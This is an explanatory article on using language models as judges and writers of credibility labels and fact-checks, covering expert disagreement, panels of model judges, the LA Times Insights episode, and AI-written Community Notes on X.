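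Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are plainly accurate and 20 are plainly misleading. Either verdict is defensible for the other 20, and the experts mark them "accurate" when they have to choose. A publisher wants to hold back every claim that someone could reasonably call misleading.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds defensible for the 20 unclear claims | Both verdicts | Only "accurate" |
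| What it ticks when it must choose | "Misleading" | "Accurate" |
| Matches with the experts' ticks | 80 | 100 |
| Correct decisions for the publisher | 100 | 80 |

The usual test picks Judge B, but Judge A is the one the publisher needs.

Experts' ticks alone don't show whether they firmly disagree. If 60 percent tick "accurate" and 40 percent tick "misleading", the two groups may firmly disagree, or all the experts may think both answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same ticks unless the form includes instructions for what to do when more than one answer seems right.

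Researchers tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency and toxicity. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen by the researchers' method, which counts every answer a rater finds reasonable. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, Mistral Small was the best judge of eight models but ranked seventh on the usual measure.

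The 31 percent figure is a worst case and rests partly on simulation. The human raters had ticked only one box, so the researchers had to assume how often the raters would also have accepted a second answer. The researchers tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. If people rarely find two answers reasonable, the loss is smaller.

The remedies take little extra work. A developer can add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it, or ask raters to tick every answer they find reasonable. For existing data, collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. But the method works only for categories such as "true" and "misleading", so it can't be applied directly to a credibility score from 0 to 100.

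### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right on 51.2 percent of items and exactly two on 38.4 percent, so the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

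Real panels are closer to the second case, as the nine models' ratings of news sites suggested. Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

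Adding more judges would help little, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 / 0.39). Giving more weight to the more accurate judges made little difference, and asking judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

A panel's disagreements can still be useful. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were correct on about 91 percent of those. On the rest, the majority was correct only 63 percent of the time. A panel that answered only when unanimous would be much more accurate, but it would leave about two thirds of the items undecided. If people reviewed all of the undecided items, they would see about 90 percent of the panel's mistakes and miss the 10 percent on which all nine judges agreed.

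### Declining, reporting a spread and asking people

A single judge could also decline to answer when its confidence is low, but this helps only if low confidence predicts errors. Lail tested this by describing 500 weighted three-sided dice to GPT-5.6 Terra and asking it to predict the results of 100 rolls. With no information about a die's weighting, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100. When it was told only that a die was weighted, its confidence fell to 0.4, yet its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Sending the lowest-confidence predictions to an expert was no better than sending randomly chosen ones.

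Instead of declining to answer, a judge can estimate how experts would split, for example that 60 percent would call a claim true and 40 percent misleading. When experts disagree, this estimate is more informative than either verdict alone, but only if it is accurate. Lail asked the same model to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The model's errors were three times as large as the expected difference between two random halves of those people, and its confidence averaged more than 90. Until judges predict these splits more accurately, it is safer to use the spread of real human ratings than a judge's estimate.

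Expert time is limited, so developers have to decide which items to send to people. Choosing the items with the least certain verdicts can waste some of that time, because more ratings help when the judge knows too little but do little when the experts themselves are split. Lail's method estimates these two sources of uncertainty separately. With enough expert time for a tenth of the sentence pairs, choosing those about which the judge knew least removed 83 percent more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so this simpler rule may be enough for now.

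Lail treats a split among experts as something that further labels can't remove. Further evidence sometimes can:

| Why two experts disagree | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One has found an official document that the other missed | Sharing the document |
| Cut-off | They count the same governments but disagree about whether these are "most states" | A written rule |
| Values | They disagree about whether an answer on the death penalty must mention victims' families | No further evidence; someone has to choose a standard |

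A developer can tell these apart by showing each expert the other's sources and reasons, then asking both to rate the item again. If their ratings converge, the dispute was probably about evidence, although one expert may just have deferred to the other. If they don't, a third opinion adds another vote but doesn't resolve the dispute.

He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. This is good advice for disputes over evidence, because a person can look for the missing document. But in a dispute over values, the verdict depends on who reviews the item. If 60 percent of qualified reviewers would call an answer fair, a randomly chosen reviewer has a 40 percent chance of calling it unfair, and a model in training would get a different reward for the same answer depending on who reviewed it. An auditor can avoid this by publishing the 60–40 split. A developer who trains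 on a single score has to either choose a standard or leave such items out, which gives the model no guidance on them.

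## Labels and fact-checks written by models for the public

Language models now write credibility labels, which tell readers how trustworthy or slanted an item is, and longer fact-checks. An auditor can publish the full range of expert opinion, but readers of a news site usually see one short verdict. They seldom know how often a model is wrong, so they have little basis for deciding how much to trust its verdict.

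### ChatGPT's fact-checks of 40 headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how people respond to fact-checks written by a language model. In the main part, run in March 2023, Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, while other groups saw ChatGPT 3.5's opinion below each one or could click to reveal it. A later group saw human fact-checks, bringing the total to 2,159 participants.

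ChatGPT caught most of the false headlines but could rarely confirm the true ones:

| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Among people who always saw ChatGPT's opinion, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. People were also about 10 points more willing to share those two false headlines, but they were 11 points more willing to share the true headlines that ChatGPT called true.

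The 9-point rise in belief comes from only two headlines, so other doubtful headlines might produce a different result. The rise may also have been a reasonable response, since 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. A reader who took "unsure" to mean "true" would have been right about 34 of the 40 headlines, or 85 percent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 percent. But participants didn't know ChatGPT's record, and their belief in the 13 true headlines it was unsure about did not rise significantly, which counts against this explanation.

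Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but the comparison with ChatGPT is uneven. The human fact-checks were all correct, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict for 21 of 40 headlines. The human fact-checks also mentioned the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected the data on them a year later. Most of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT was usually unsure about. The difference in accuracy alone could therefore explain much of the gap, particularly as the researchers didn't tell participants that people had written the fact-checks.

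### Experiments with better models

Later models can search the web, so they should be unsure less often. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested a web-searching chatbot, based on GPT-5.1, on 705 Americans. In the larger of two experiments, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines, asked the chatbot about each one and then rated them again. The researchers made one version of the chatbot lean left and another lean right by changing their instructions and the outlets they could search.

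Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's views, where trust rose less if the chatbot was politically distant too. But wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed people's trust. Better models make fewer mistakes, but readers don't seem to become much better at ignoring the ones that remain. Because participants rated the same headlines before and after the chat, some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

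Other experiments also found that models can correct false beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), personalised replies moved people's ratings 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's own ability to tell true from false. If people don't get better at judging claims themselves, they depend on the model being right each time.

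### Human-made labels in surveys and in daily life

Labels by human fact-checkers work well in surveys. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent. Even among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced sharing by more than 16 percent. Because the warnings were on false information, the study doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong.

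Labels on whole sites seem to have much less effect in daily life. In a 2022 field experiment in Science Advances, Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts credibility labels beside links in search results and social feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read. The labels also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There was some evidence that the heaviest consumers of misinformation moved to better sources.

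These results are compatible. Readers learn from a warning on a headline that a particular claim is false, but regular readers of mainstream news learn little from a site label that they don't already know. People who seek out an unreliable site by name, as most visitors from Bing did in Greene and colleagues' study, may have already decided to trust it.

Other field experiments have found small effects. Glauser describes advertisements that reminded people to consider accuracy before sharing. In an experiment with 33 million Facebook users, the advertisements reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.6 percent among people who had shared it before. On Twitter the reduction was up to 6.3 percent. These were reminders rather than labels, but the results suggest that a 25 percent effect in a survey may not carry over to a busy feed.

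### The Los Angeles Times labels

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began attaching model-written analysis, called Insights, to opinion pieces. The newspaper's owner, Soon-Shiong (2025), explained in *A letter to readers* that Insights placed a piece on the political spectrum, summarised its ideas and offered different views from other sources. The label used a five-point scale from "left" to "right". According to Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered Bias Meter*, the startup Particle supplied the label and Perplexity's models wrote the counterarguments. The Decoder reports that no journalist reviewed the output before publication.

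A day after the launch, the newspaper took Insights off a column by Gustavo Arellano marking 100 years since Anaheim removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes the offending note, which said that some local histories described the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

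The managing editor, Hector Becerra, later said that people had misread the note and that it didn't defend the Klan. The last four words support his reading, because they criticise the histories for playing down the threat. Arellano also pointed out that news reports had left those words out. But a reader in a hurry could make the same mistake. The larger problem is that Insights was designed to offer a different view. A column about the history of a hate group may have no reasonable opposing view, and a model that has to produce one may write something that sounds like a defence, so it should be able to offer none.

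Benton (2025) objected to the political label in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, arguing that such ratings make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. For example, a conservative who finds an argument convincing might resist it after seeing the word "left". The newspaper could have tested this by hiding the label from randomly chosen readers and comparing their views afterwards with those of readers who saw it. Management did not reply when journalists asked how readers were responding to Insights, according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025).

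By April 2025 the newspaper had "moved on" from Soon-Shiong's plan for a separate "bias meter", which it never launched, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Becerra said he was relieved. Insights continued to appear on other opinion pieces, and the newspaper's undated page about it, *L.A. Times Insights*, still describes it in the present tense.

### How a Community Note earns its place

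On X, a note written by a model has to pass the same user vote as one written by a person, so the two can be compared on the same posts. Li and Bakker (2026) made this comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts that users had flagged, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The analysis used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could see which notes were AI-made.

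The system used Grok 4 Fast to search the web and X. GPT-5 mini then decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29 percent of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7 percent because of a lack of evidence.

A simple majority of raters isn't enough for X to display a note. The algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach known as bridging. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as follows:

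predicted rating = constant + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The algorithm finds the values that best fit the actual ratings. It has no data on the raters' politics, but the positions it estimates for them closely match left and right. If one side likes a note much more than the other does, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X displays a note only if that score passes a threshold.

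Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Note A has more supporters, but Note B has the higher bridging score. If the two sides' positions are −1 and +1 and everyone is equally generous, the bridging score follows the last column.

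### Whether approval measures accuracy

X displayed 13.1 percent of the model's notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. Timing may explain much of this gap. The model could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The scoring algorithm pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

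To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Of the model's notes, 2.4 percent would have been displayed, compared with 1.9 percent of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model's lead also depended on the raters' politics. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, its notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, they scored only about 0.01 higher, which may be due to chance.

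None of this directly measures accuracy, as the raters' own reasons suggest:

| Reason given by raters | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Cites good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters preferred the model's sources and tone, but the difference in how often they called notes "incorrect" could be due to chance. Only raters who found fault with a note could choose that reason, and fewer found fault with the model's notes, so raters may still have seen fewer errors in the model's notes overall. Raters who chose "not needed" often objected that the model had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

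Li and Bakker also scored the sources using Lin and colleagues' combined expert rating. The model's sources averaged 0.79 and the human writers' 0.75, but the rating covered only 60 percent of the model's links and 42 percent of the human writers'. It also doesn't measure whether a note reports its source correctly.

Bridging should catch many partisan errors, because people on one side will usually object to a false note that favors the other. It is less useful against errors that neither side notices, such as a wrong date in a politely written note. It can also hide true notes. For example, X may never display a correct note about a politician inventing a statistic if the politician's supporters reject it. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, a conference abstract about the same experiment, describes success in this system as depending on "acceptance across disagreement",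 which is more exact than describing it as accuracy.

Experts could test how closely the two are related by checking a random sample of displayed and hidden notes without knowing who wrote them or how people voted. This is becoming more important because eight AI bots were writing half of X's Community Notes, according to a May 2026 Indicator headline that Li and Bakker cite. If a few systems share a blind spot, raters may see the same error in many notes.

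For judgements of slant, however, acceptance by both sides may be a reasonable standard. No reference source defines the neutral position, and wording that both sides find fair is at least evidence of fairness. A platform could therefore use bridging to choose between two accurate notes, and leave accuracy to someone who checks the evidence.

### What a label should disclose

A label is most likely to mislead when experts disagree and it doesn't say so. One that showed only a combined score, for instance, would hide the fact that experts disagree far more about Common Dreams than about Fox News. A more useful label might contain the following, here for an imaginary outlet:

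| Part of the label | Example |
|---|---|
| What it rates | Accuracy of news reports from the past year, not political position |
| Who rated it, and when | A named model and version, 3 November 2026; no human review |
| Expert ratings | Four experts, from 35 to 80 out of 100; they disagree about headlines |
| Appeal | A link to the evidence, a form for objections and a list of past corrections |

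Stating what a rating covers would prevent some misreadings. Soon-Shiong wrote in his letter that Insights did not judge a piece's quality, but a reader who saw only the label "left" could take it as criticism. Similarly, ChatGPT's "unsure" often meant that it had no information about an event, which is different from finding good evidence on both sides, and a label should distinguish the two.

A label's date matters because outlets change and new evidence appears, and the model's name lets others test the same version. Disclosing the use of a model may reduce the label's influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people had less confidence in articles marked as written by ChatGPT. On X, readers respond to the name Grok differently depending on their party. Disclosure can also increase a label's influence. In a study cited by He and colleagues, warnings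 from AI worked better than those from other sources among people who distrust news organisations. Either way, readers can't judge how far to trust a rater if the label doesn't name it.

Readers can use the range of expert ratings to see how much another expert's verdict might differ. If the range is wide, the label should also give the reason, because a dispute over what counts as slant may take longer to resolve than one over missing evidence.

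Publishers and readers need a way to challenge a rating. The Los Angeles Times invited readers to report errors, and it removed the Klan note within a day, but by then the note was national news. A routine appeal would require the platform to publish its criteria and give the case to someone other than the rating's author. In research Glauser describes on who might hear such appeals, Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to lay people, but could accept a lay jury as at least equally trustworthy if it was large, had discussed the case and represented both parties equally. Such a jury would be better suited to disputes about slant than to disputes about documents that few jurors could interpret.

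### Will readers use the extra information?

One objection to detailed labels is that many people won't read them. When DeVerna et al. let participants choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them, but the rest opened an average of 7.5 out of 40. He et al. also cite evidence that people often treat a warning as a quick cue and don't look into the reasons behind it.

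In some studies, labels worked better when they gave more detail or explained how they were produced. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of detail with 304 people, who judged factual claims and opinions before and after seeing a model's answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, which is an advantage only if the answer is right. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which misleading explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, so a detailed label may need more checking than a one-word verdict.

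A visible range might also lead people to dismiss the label. Someone who likes an outlet could pick the highest rating and ignore the others. DeVerna and colleagues' result for "unsure" answers gives this worry some support, as does Wu and colleagues' finding that people were more likely to go against the model when it expressed low confidence. But those people had often misunderstood which answer the model had given, and clearer wording might prevent that. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which well-expressed uncertainty improved trust and performance, and another in which it reduced reliance on wrong answers.

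These experiments varied how confident one model sounded but didn't show readers a range of ratings from several experts, so it's unclear from them whether a range does more harm than good. A platform could test this by randomly showing readers either a verdict alone or a verdict with a range, both for outlets on which experts agree and for those on which they don't. If experts disagree about an outlet as widely as they do about Common Dreams, readers are right to give its label little weight. The range would do harm if readers also began to ignore labels on which experts agree.

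Until someone runs such a test, a sensible compromise is to show a short verdict, with a plain warning such as "experts disagree" where the range is wide, and put the ratings and reasons one click away. Most readers may never click, but the publisher of a wrongly rated outlet probably will, and needs to know what the rating was based on to make a useful appeal.
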